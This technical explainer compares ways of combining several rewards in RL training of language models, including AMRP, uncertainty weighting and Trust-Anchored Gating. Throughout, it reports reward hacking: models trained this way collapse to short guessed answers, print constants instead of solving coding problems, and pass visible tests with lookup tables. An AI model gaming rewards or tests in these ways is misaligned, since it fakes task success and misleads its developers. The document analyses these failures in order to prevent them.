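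The overall score also penalises unfinished answers several times, because a response that stops at the token limit gets no length reward, has no closed answer block and usually contains no final answer. AMRP's model often ran out of tokens on hard problems, which need long reasoning. On AIME, it scored only 42.7 for format and 41.8 for length. Accuracy alone is the better measure here because it already counts an unfinished response as wrong. Developers who pay for every token might still care that more than half of the AIME answers ran too long.

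Most of AMRP's advantage over equal weights came from avoiding a loss of accuracy. Compared with the untrained model, AMRP's accuracy was almost the same on MATH-500 (86.4 to 86.6) and higher on AMC (55.3 to 63.6) and AIME (26.0 to 32.0). AMC has only 83 problems and AIME 30. The researchers ran each of these problems 32 times, but the model always chose its most likely next token, so the repeats add little information.

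A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, didn't collapse. Its accuracy rose from 8.5 to 15.9 with equal weights and to 18.6 with AMRP, which kept format and length at about 97. AMRP also gave a slightly higher overall score than equal weights. Whether a model collapses therefore depends on the model as well as the rewards.

The effect of equal weights also depends on the training algorithm. Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 54.3 with PPO and 52.5 with GDPO, so neither came close to the collapse under GRPO. AMRP raised these figures to 57.8 and 57.2.

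### Was it the adapting that helped?

AMRP might have worked only because it gave accuracy a large weight. Yuan and colleagues tested this with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which gave an accuracy of 45.9. That accuracy weight is too small for a fair test, because a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements scores 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, the same as a correct answer that meets neither. They report no run with a fixed accuracy weight of 2.6 or more, so their results don't separate the benefit of adapting the weights from the benefit of weighting accuracy heavily.

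Adapting the weight could still be useful because developers rarely know the right fixed weight in advance. Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

The researchers also removed each signal in turn, and tried adding the signals instead of multiplying them.

| Version of AMRP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| complete | 60.7 |
| without shortfall | 57.0 |
| without volatility | 56.3 |
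| without progress | 57.1 |
| signals added instead of multiplied | 57.6 |

They conclude that all three signals matter, but these differences may be partly chance. In another run, they started with the weights 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 and then let AMRP adjust them. If AMRP recalculates the weights at every step, as it does by default, the starting weights affect only the first step of training. Yet accuracy ended at 57.4 instead of 60.7, a difference about as large as those in the table. Also, most of the drop in the ablations came from AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

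The 23-point gap between AMRP and equal weights is much harder to attribute to chance. Across 12 combinations of settings, AMRP's accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7, well above the 37.5 for equal weights. The headline figure of 60.7 is the highest of the 12, so a repeat would probably come out somewhat lower. The version without the shortfall signal also did well, which makes sense if volatility mostly measures the same thing as shortfall.

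### Answers with citations and open-ended questions

In the second task, models answered questions using three retrieved passages and cited the passages that supported each statement. One reward measured correctness and the other measured citation quality. Weighting the two equally tended to favour citation quality. In one example, the correct answer, "Rob Davies", appeared in the passages. The model cited the relevant passage and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

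| Model | Weights | Correctness | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 37.1 | 48.4 |
| | equal | 38.4 | 63.7 |
| | inverse rule | 40.0 | 75.2 |
| | delta rule | 42.8 | 46.9 |
| | AMRP | 43.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | before training | 33.7 | 46.8 |
| | equal | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| | inverse rule | 53.1 | 79.1 |
| | delta rule | 42.4 | 53.3 |
| | AMRP | 65.7 | 85.4 |

AMRP raised both the citation and correctness scores with both models, so neither gain came at the other's expense. Of the two rules it was compared with, the inverse rule did better on this task, whereas the delta rule had done better in mathematics.

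Much of Llama's gain came from ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. Its correctness score on ELI5 was 21.7 before training, fell to 14.8 with equal weights and rose to 65.3 with AMRP. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with two older Llama models, correctness on ELI5 never exceeded 19.1. The jump could be real progress, or the model could have found a flaw in the automatic check, which uses a language model to decide whether the answer supports a list of claims. Yuan and colleagues used the same check for training and testing, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

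In the third task, a reward model called ArmoRM scored answers to general requests for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average score for Qwen3-4B rose from 57.9 before training to 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with AMRP. For Llama, the figures were 77.8, 81.0 and 81.6. The three scores tend to rise together, so AMRP had little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM also produced the final scores, and nobody checked whether people preferred the answers.

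### Uncertainty weighting

An older and very popular rule does almost the reverse. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained a network to label the objects in street scenes and estimate how far away they were. They let the network learn the weight of each loss by treating some of the error in each task as random noise. For two tasks with squared errors, the total is:

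loss = L1/(2σ1²) + L2/(2σ2²) + log σ1 + log σ2

L1 and L2 are the losses for the two tasks, and σ1 and σ2 are the estimated amounts of noise, which the network learns along with everything else. A large σ reduces the weight of a task, and the logarithm stops σ from growing without limit. The best σ for a given loss L follows in three steps:

1. The part of the total that depends on one σ is L/(2σ²) + log σ. Its derivative with respect to σ is −L/σ³ + 1/σ.
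2. The derivative is zero when σ² = L, which is the minimum.
3. The weight of the task is 1/(2σ²), so the best weight is 1/(2L).

The harder a task currently is, the less weight it gets, so a task with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 5 and one with a loss of 2 gets 0.25. Suppose each loss in the mathematics experiment were the amount by which the reward fell short of 1, which is 0.91 for accuracy and 0.06 each for format and length. Weights inversely proportional to these losses, scaled to average 1, would be 0.10 for accuracy and 1.45 each for format and length. AMRP's shortfall signal instead gives 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for format and length.

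Reducing the weight of hard tasks makes sense if their losses are high because of noise. If the distance labels are inaccurate, training cannot remove the resulting error, and a large weight would only devote more of the training to it. In one of Kendall and colleagues' comparisons, the error in estimated depth was 0.640 pixels for a network trained on depth alone, 0.573 with the best fixed weights they tried and 0.533 with learned weights.

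Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, derived the inverse relationship for several kinds of loss. They also found that learned weights adjust slowly. After a poor start, the weights took about 100 passes through the data to recover, a quarter of the training run. Calculating the weights directly from the current losses avoids this delay.

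They also compared the weighting rules with an exhaustive search for good fixed weights. On street scenes, a small network with equal weights did 59.9% worse on average than separate networks for each task. Uncertainty weighting reduced this gap to 9.0%, and the best fixed weights reduced it to 1.9%. With a larger network, the differences shrank and uncertainty weighting did slightly better than the search. Adaptive weights may therefore be most useful when a search would take too many training runs, as it can with many rewards.

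The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) contrasts uncertainty weighting with Dynamic Task Prioritization, an earlier method that, like AMRP, gives more weight to hard tasks. It suggests that uncertainty weighting suits noisy labels and that prioritising hard tasks suits clean labels. Checking a mathematical answer against a reference gives a reward with very little noise, so mathematics is a favourable test for AMRP.

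### When a reward lags for the wrong reason

AMRP doesn't test whether a reward is valid, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a faulty safety grader approves only answers that contain a standard disclaimer. Its scores average 0.1, while accuracy and format both average 0.6. The shortfall signal gives the faulty grader a weight of 2.2 and the other two 0.4 each. A wrong, badly formatted answer with the disclaimer therefore scores 2.2, while a correct, well-formatted answer without it scores 0.8. Once the model learns to add the disclaimer, the grader's mean rises and its weight falls, but nothing trains the model to stop adding it.

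A sound reward can also lag permanently because the model can't do much better. If most of the problems are too hard for the model, accuracy stays low and keeps most of the weight, even when further training on accuracy achieves nothing. *JudgePanel* (2026), a paper on training a model to judge answers, compares each reward with a fixed target instead of with the other rewards. Developers can then set a low target for a difficult reward, but they have to know what is achievable, much as they have to know the right limits when using multipliers.

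The lagging reward may also be the less important one. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that makes each weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, which is the main ingredient of AMRP's volatility signal. When they trained a model to call software tools, its correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while its format reward had barely begun to improve. The rule therefore moved weight from correctness to format. Accuracy on a separate benchmark was still 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. In a task where correctness could still improve slowly, the same shift might do harm.

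Even when every reward is sound, AMRP prioritizes accuracy only while accuracy lags. With format and length at 0.94, the shortfall signal alone stops ranking a correct answer that meets neither of those requirements above a wrong answer that meets both once accuracy reaches about 0.74. Developers can multiply AMRP's weights by fixed preferences. When Yuan and colleagues did this with preferences of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, accuracy was 60.2, about the same as without them. Under any of these weights, a wrong answer still earns some reward for its format and length, which a gate can remove.

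## Paying auxiliary rewards only for correct answers

Li and colleagues, who reported the collapse of MO-GRPO in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a gate to stop wrong answers from earning auxiliary rewards. They designed the gate after proving that GRPO can drift towards the easier of two rewards when the training score treats them alike, even if both rewards are sound.

### Why the easier reward wins

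In their model, a policy can respond to a prompt in three ways. Each response gets a primary reward (such as for correctness) and an auxiliary reward (such as for brevity), both either 0 or 1. The policy can give a useless response, which gets 0 for both, a quick guess, which is always short and occasionally correct, or a full solution, which is usually correct and occasionally short.

Two numbers describe the difficulty of the task. Joint success is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for guesses and solutions. Primary success is the chance that a solution is correct when it doesn't earn both. With joint success at 0.1 and primary success at 0.9, the outcomes are:

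| Outcome | Quick guess | Full solution |
|---|---|---|
| correct and short | 10% | 10% |
| correct but long | 0% | 81% |
| short but wrong | 90% | 0% |
| neither | 0% | 9% |

If the training score is the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, a guess earns 1.10 on average and a solution earns 1.01. The guess scores higher because it earns 0.9 more for brevity and only 0.81 less for correctness. Suppose the true value of a response is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity. A guess is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.19, and a solution is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.83.

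The theorem covers every symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning that the score doesn't depend on which of the two a response earned. One reward must score higher than none, and both must score at least as high as one. If joint and primary success are both below 1, the average GRPO update leads to a policy that always guesses, whatever policy it started from. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

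1. Compare a guess with a solution. With probability 0.1, each earns both rewards. Otherwise the guess always earns one reward, and the solution earns one only 90% of the time.
2. If the other responses in a group stay the same, a higher reward never lowers a response's advantage. The average advantage is therefore higher for guesses than for solutions, and lowest for useless responses.
3. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the average is positive for guesses and negative for useless responses, which die out.
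4. Once only guesses and solutions remain, guesses have a positive average advantage and solutions a negative one, so guesses take over.

The takeover can be slow and hard to anticipate. In a simulation that began with 45% solutions and 5% guesses, solutions first became more common, but guesses then replaced them and reached 99% after 10,235 updates. With other success rates, reaching 99% took about a million updates. The theorem predicts where training ends, but a real run may stop long before that.

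Whether this counts as gaming also depends on the true objective. Someone who valued brevity as much as correctness would be right to prefer the guess. In the model, a solution is worth more than the guess only if the true weight of correctness, multiplied by primary success, exceeds the true weight of brevity.

### Why a small weight may not help

The obvious remedy is to give brevity a small weight, such as 0.1, and correctness a weight of 0.9. The table shows the result under GRPO for two groups of four answers.

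| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| one short wrong answer, three long wrong ones | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| one long correct answer, one short wrong one, two long wrong ones | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.72, −0.40, −0.66, −0.66 |

When the group contains a correct answer, the short wrong answer gets a negative advantage, as intended. When no answer is correct, the short wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only correct answer in a group of four would get if correctness were the only reward. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that shrinks with the weight.

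Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. Qwen3-4B, one of the models in Li and colleagues' experiments, answered 4.9% of the test problems correctly before training. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, about two thirds of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer.

Li and colleagues also calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be relative to the primary weight for training to end in solutions. They used a version of the model in which no response can earn both rewards.

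| Primary success | Largest safe weight, starting with 85% solutions | Largest safe weight, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | anything below 1 | anything below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

When primary success was 0.2, even a weight of 0.001 failed from the better starting point. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so in this model no single weight is safe for every prompt.

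Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Without that step, the largest safe weight would equal the primary success rate, so a weight of 0.1 would be safe at a success rate of 0.2. Li and colleagues trained models without the division, but only with equal weights, so they have no evidence on whether a small weight would be enough without the division.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

Their own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), chooses a primary reward and then makes the others depend on it. To choose, developers train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure each copy's per-token KL divergence from the original model on answers the copy writes. The reward whose copy diverges least becomes the primary reward. Developers then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

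The idea is that an exploit, such as replying to every problem with the same number, is usually text that the original model almost never produced, and KL divergence is most sensitive to such text. In the brevity test with Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 for the copy trained on brevity and 1.01 for the copy trained on correctness. Across all the tests with Qwen3 models of two sizes, the auxiliary reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did, so the rule always picked correctness. The order reversed when Li and colleagues averaged over the original model's answers instead of the trained model's. Brevity then scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, because the original model's answers almost never include the exploit.

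But a reward with a small divergence isn't necessarily important. In the three-response model, the divergence after long training on one reward is −log of the original probability of the response that earns it. If a model already uses the right format in 90% of answers but is correct in only 5%, the divergence is 0.11 for format and 3.0 for correctness, so the rule would make format the primary reward. Developers nearly always know which reward measures the task itself, so it seems safer for them to choose the primary reward.

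For one auxiliary reward, the gate is:

R = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

The weight λ sets how much the auxiliary reward adds for a correct answer. The table compares the gate at λ = 1 with three other rules. The minimum rule gives the lower of the two rewards.

| Outcome | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| auxiliary only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
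| primary only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 1, the gate differs from equal weights only in giving no reward to a wrong but well-formatted answer, which breaks its tie with a right but badly formatted one. In the group of four from the first section, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The right but badly formatted answer now has the advantage of 0.30.

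Li and colleagues prove that, in the three-response model, training with the gate converges to solutions from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as solutions sometimes succeed and joint success is below 1. A short wrong answer earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive in any group. But convergence can again take about a million updates when primary success is low.

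### Results in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with at most 512 tokens per answer. In one test, the auxiliary reward was 1 for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it was 1 if the model's final answer was a negative number, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. Both rewards are synthetic, and the second is deliberately useless. The table gives the larger model's results on 1,498 held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four tries.

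| Training | Pass@4, brevity test | Average tokens | Pass@4, negative-number test | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
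| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

In the brevity test, every rule except TAG produced a model that answered with a nine-token template containing a guessed number. TAG kept most of the accuracy, with answers 44% shorter than those from training on correctness alone. The guessing models still scored higher than the untrained model, probably because the untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so many must have hit the length limit before reaching a result.

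The negative-number test is weaker evidence for TAG than it appears from the table. When almost no answer can earn both rewards, the gate gives 0.5 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO's rescaling makes this identical to training on correctness alone, so TAG could hardly fail. The test is more informative about the other rules because it shows how completely a worthless reward can dominate training under them.

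It also shows that a small auxiliary weight is unreliable. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the larger model accurate in the negative-number test, but the smaller model ended up giving negative answers almost 100% of the time with every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed this.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. With equal weights and a coefficient of 0.01, the larger model still collapsed in both tests. With a coefficient of 1, it stayed close to the original and hardly learned anything. Li and colleagues didn't test any coefficients between these two.

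### Different reasons for the same collapse

The collapsed models in the brevity test look alike, but the rules failed for different reasons. We can calculate the average reward each rule would give three of the finished models from the measured rates of correct, short, and correct-and-short answers.

| Finished model | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guesses (trained with equal weights) | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
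| trained on correctness only | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| trained with TAG | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

With equal weights, guessing earns the most, so training produced guesses. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing earns the least of the three, yet training still ended in guesses. The likely cause is GRPO's rescaling, which cancels the small weight in groups without a correct answer.

The minimum rule gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to this rule. TAG's model would get a reward of 0.33 under it, compared with 0.21 for guesses, but training didn't produce such a policy. Before training, only 0.3% of answers were both correct and short, and the rule gives no reward for a long correct answer. The first rewarded answers were probably lucky guesses, and training then made guessing more common.

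The Lagrangian version added a bonus for brevity whose weight adjusted automatically until half of the answers were short. Once more than half were short, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model never recovered, because it had almost stopped writing solutions, so GRPO had none to reinforce and could only improve the guesses. This design was much simpler than the best methods of Moskovitz and colleagues, which set a target for every reward and kept the policy close to the original, so the collapse doesn't show that those methods would fail.

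The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because standardising each reward separately gives different advantages to a response that earns only correctness and one that earns only brevity. In the simulation, MO-GRPO ended up producing guesses when joint success was 0.1 but kept producing solutions when it was 0.2. With the Qwen3 models, it had no result as favourable as the one at 0.2.

### What the gate costs

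Pass@4 makes TAG look slightly better than single-attempt accuracy does. On a single try, Qwen3-4B was correct 50.3% of the time after training on correctness alone and 43.8% with TAG. Short wrong answers also rose from about 8% of all answers to 37%, although the gate gives no reward for them. It gives no reward for long wrong answers either, so the reward does nothing to preserve careful work on problems the model can't solve. A model that learns to answer briefly on problems it can solve probably starts doing the same on the others.

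Changing λ did little to recover the lost accuracy. For the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4, and accuracy on a single try stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% when rewarding correctness alone. Developers therefore don't have to tune λ carefully.

Accuracy fell further for two Llama models, where the brevity limit was 128 tokens. Training on correctness alone gave both models 76.6% accuracy. TAG reached 65.7% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.7% with the 8-billion one, and the Lagrangian version also stayed above 60% on both. Equal weights and the minimum rule didn't always collapse, because some of the models learned to reason within 128 tokens. The collapse is therefore less universal than one might expect from the theorem. When a correct answer needs many tokens, rewarding brevity can still lower accuracy, even with a gate.

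Two other results show how developers could miss a collapse. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, equal weights in the negative-number test matched training on correctness alone for most of the run, but accuracy then fell to 4.4%, against 70.8% for correctness alone. Developers who ended the run earlier would not have seen the collapse. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on problems that were very hard for it, equal weights gave an accuracy of 17.2%, compared with 20.1% for correctness alone, and the median answer was only eight tokens long. A model that can solve few problems anyway loses little accuracy by guessing, so developers have to look at its answers to notice.

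TAG also worked with both auxiliary rewards at once. Qwen3-4B was correct 45.2% of the time, gave negative answers no more often than usual, and kept 66% of its answers under 200 tokens. With equal weights for the three rewards, the model was correct 1.8% of the time.

### Faster programs

The same approach can reward fast code. Li and colleagues collected programming problems with a large test input and trained the two Qwen3 models with a primary reward for passing all tests. In one experiment, the auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs manage. In the other, the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. The results for Qwen3-4B on 185 held-out problems were:

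| Training | Pass@4, 60 ms limit | Average running time | Correct and faster than the reference solution | Pass@4, 3 ms limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.459 | 383 ms | 11.3% | 0.459 |
| correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 16.4% | 0.593 |
| equal weights | 0.350 | 63 ms | 20.1% | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.372 | 49 ms | 20.8% | 0.123 |
| TAG | 0.595 | 434 ms | 21.5% | 0.585 |

With equal weights, many programs printed a constant without reading the input. TAG matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone and made programs about 11% faster on average. In one example, the model replaced a pair of nested loops with a single pass through the data, which is the kind of improvement the auxiliary reward was meant to encourage.

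The gain in speed is less certain than the protection of accuracy. The running times include those of incorrect programs, and with the smaller model, TAG didn't increase the share of programs that were correct and faster than the reference solution (9.9%, compared with 10.3% for correctness alone). With the larger model, equal weights and MO-GRPO came close to TAG on this measure, so they taught it to write some fast, correct programs, but also many fast, incorrect ones.

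### Gates for graded rewards

TAG's guarantee applies to rewards that are either 0 or 1. *GDPO* describes a gate from earlier work for graded rewards, which gives the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues found that models often optimise the easier reward whatever its weight, and that this gate gave better results on the prioritised reward than a larger weight did. Once the easier reward no longer dominated, changing its weight also had more predictable effects. This is useful support from a separate group, although they were mainly testing another method.

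The form of the gate matters if the primary reward can be negative. Liu and colleagues' reward for calling software tools correctly runs from −3 to 3. Under TAG's formula at λ = 1, a completely wrong call would score −3 if correctly formatted and −1.5 if not, so training would discourage good formatting. A threshold avoids this, as does shifting the primary reward so that its minimum is 0.

Developers who use a threshold also have to decide where to set it. If a program has to pass 80% of its tests before its speed is rewarded, training may produce fast programs that pass only 80%. Passing the remaining tests would still increase the primary reward, but speed may be easier to improve.

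### A search agent with five rewards

Before the failed attempts to standardise each reward separately, Verma trained the same kind of Wikipedia-searching model with a plain sum of the same five terms. The accuracy term was F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "Ouagadougou" and the model writes "capital city Ouagadougou", one of its three words matches and no reference word is missing, so F1 is 0.5. The grounding term rewarded answers that used words from the retrieved passages, and the other three terms penalised searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

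Around step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8% of test questions on average. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

He attributes this to the model collecting the rewards for good searching without doing the harder work of finding the answer. He also writes that the model learned to search a lot, but his table shows about one search per question at step 1,000. Because every search was penalized, the model would lose less reward by searching once and copying an answer from the retrieved text than by searching repeatedly.

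His remedy was a gate:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − search cost − repetition − malformed commands)

Each term in the brackets has its own weight, and σ is the function that reward models use to turn a score into a probability. The gate, F1 × σ(F1), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0.4 from the terms in the brackets for good search behaviour, while a partly right answer with an F1 of 0.3 earns nothing from them. Under the plain sum, the wrong answer scores higher, 0.4 against 0.3. With the gate, the wrong answer scores 0 and the partly right one still scores 0.3.

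When an answer is wrong, the gate also removes the penalties. A wrong answer after ten repeated searches scores 0, the same as a wrong answer after one. Elsewhere in the book, Verma recommends applying penalties for malformed commands, unsafe actions and repetition even when the task fails, which would be a sensible correction to his formula.

### What the ablations show

Verma then changed parts of the gated design to see what mattered.

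| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| F1 as the only reward | excessive searching and collapse; stopped at about step 600 |
| plain sum instead of the gate | survived, but got worse |
| fixed gate that doesn't respond to F1 | worst of the changes to the gate and training method |
| no Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping the model's answers varied | survived, but unstable and worse on multi-step questions |

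Training on correctness alone was safe in the mathematics experiments, but the F1-only run collapsed. Verma suggests that several rewards keep training going because they don't all stop providing a signal at once. A simpler possible explanation is that nothing in the F1-only reward discouraged pointless searches. If that is right, the search penalty prevented collapse when several rewards were used, and the number of rewards didn't matter.

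Training with the plain sum didn't collapse in this comparison, although it had collapsed twice in the earlier run. Something else in the training setup must therefore have changed the outcome, and Verma concludes that the gate improves training quality but doesn't prevent collapse. Tests of the individual auxiliary terms were even less conclusive. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the search cost at about step 250, and the one without the repetition penalty hadn't started.

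All this evidence comes from one practitioner, and his measurements are noisy. Two evaluations of his best model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hadn't found out why. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that he attributes to gaming. He calculates that establishing a difference of 5 points takes about 16 training runs of each version. The search agent is a plausible example, in a more realistic task, of the failure that Li and colleagues studied, but it can't show how much a gate helps.

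### Does the gate have to be smooth?

Verma argues that a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 would destabilise training, and that his smooth gate is better because it keeps the reward differentiable. This misunderstands how GRPO uses a reward. Training never differentiates the reward, as a short derivation shows:

1. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers y, of π(y) × R(y), where π(y) is the probability of the answer.
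2. Changing the model's parameters changes π(y). It doesn't change R(y), because a given answer always earns the same reward.
3. The gradient of the average is therefore the sum of R(y) × ∇π(y), which equals the average of R(y) × ∇log π(y) over the policy's own answers.

A reward that jumps is no harder to use than a smooth one, because the reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient of the log probability. In GRPO, that number is the advantage instead. The all-or-nothing reward for a correct answer in *DeepSeek-R1* is an example of a reward that jumps.

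A graded gate can still help when no answer in a group matches the reference exactly but some come close. A gate that opens only for an exact match gives no reward for search behaviour in any of these answers, while Verma's gate gives some reward for it in the closer ones. This benefit comes from F1 being graded, so multiplying by F1 alone, without σ, would also provide it, as would a gate with a few steps.

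Verma didn't compare smooth and sharp gates in his ablations, and in a later chapter he lists the search agent's gate as a "hard" gate that worked. Li and colleagues used a primary reward of 0 or 1, so their gate was either shut or open. It gave stable results in most of their tests.

### When no answer is correct

If every answer in a group is wrong, a gate gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. This is better than learning to guess, but a gate can't help a model that never succeeds, and it can't teach simple skills first. A model that doesn't yet know how to write a valid search command will rarely find an answer, and if the reward for valid commands depends on finding one, the model may never start to learn.

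Verma suggests training such a model on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. He also recommends dividing the auxiliary rewards into three kinds:

- **Always paid.** Valid commands, safe actions and the avoidance of loops count even when the task fails.
- **Paid for confirmed progress.** For a model that fills in web forms, the check is whether the right values are in the fields, and clicking on the fields earns nothing.
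- **Paid only after success or confirmed progress.** Speed and a small number of steps belong here, because a model can easily achieve both by giving up.

An auxiliary reward given regardless of correctness brings back the gaming of a single metric on a small scale, because it alone determines the advantages in a group of wrong answers. The harm depends on whether the rewarded behaviour interferes with solving the task. A model loses nothing by first learning to write valid commands, which don't interfere, but learning to write nine-token answers is harmful because they leave no room for reasoning.

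Safety should count even when the answer is wrong. If a coding assistant earns its safety reward only for programs that pass the tests, a failing program that deletes a user's files scores the same as a harmless failing program. At λ = 1, an unsafe program that passes would earn 0.5, more than a safe one that fails. A limit on harm, like the one in Safe RLHF, works better because it applies whether or not the program works.

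### When the primary reward is wrong

A gate also depends entirely on the primary reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatically checked rewards, gives an example. A language model has to carry out a series of replacements and get all of them right, but the automatic check covers only the last pair. An answer with the right last pair and errors elsewhere therefore earns the same reward as a correct one, and a gate based on this check would give both the auxiliary rewards.

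The gate can even make gaming worse, because exploits are often quick and short. Suppose a coding assistant can pass the visible tests with either a fast lookup table or a slow genuine program, and the auxiliary reward is for speed. With the tests alone, both programs would get a reward of 1. TAG at λ = 1 gives 1 to the table and 0.5 to the genuine program. In a group with two of each, the tables get an advantage of 1 and the genuine programs get −1.

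Choosing the primary reward by its drift might not prevent this. Li and colleagues assume that at least one of the rewards has no improbable shortcut, and acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. A shortcut that the original model already takes fairly often, such as a special case for a visible test, would cause little drift. To detect it, developers still need to run hidden tests on the answers that earned the full reward.
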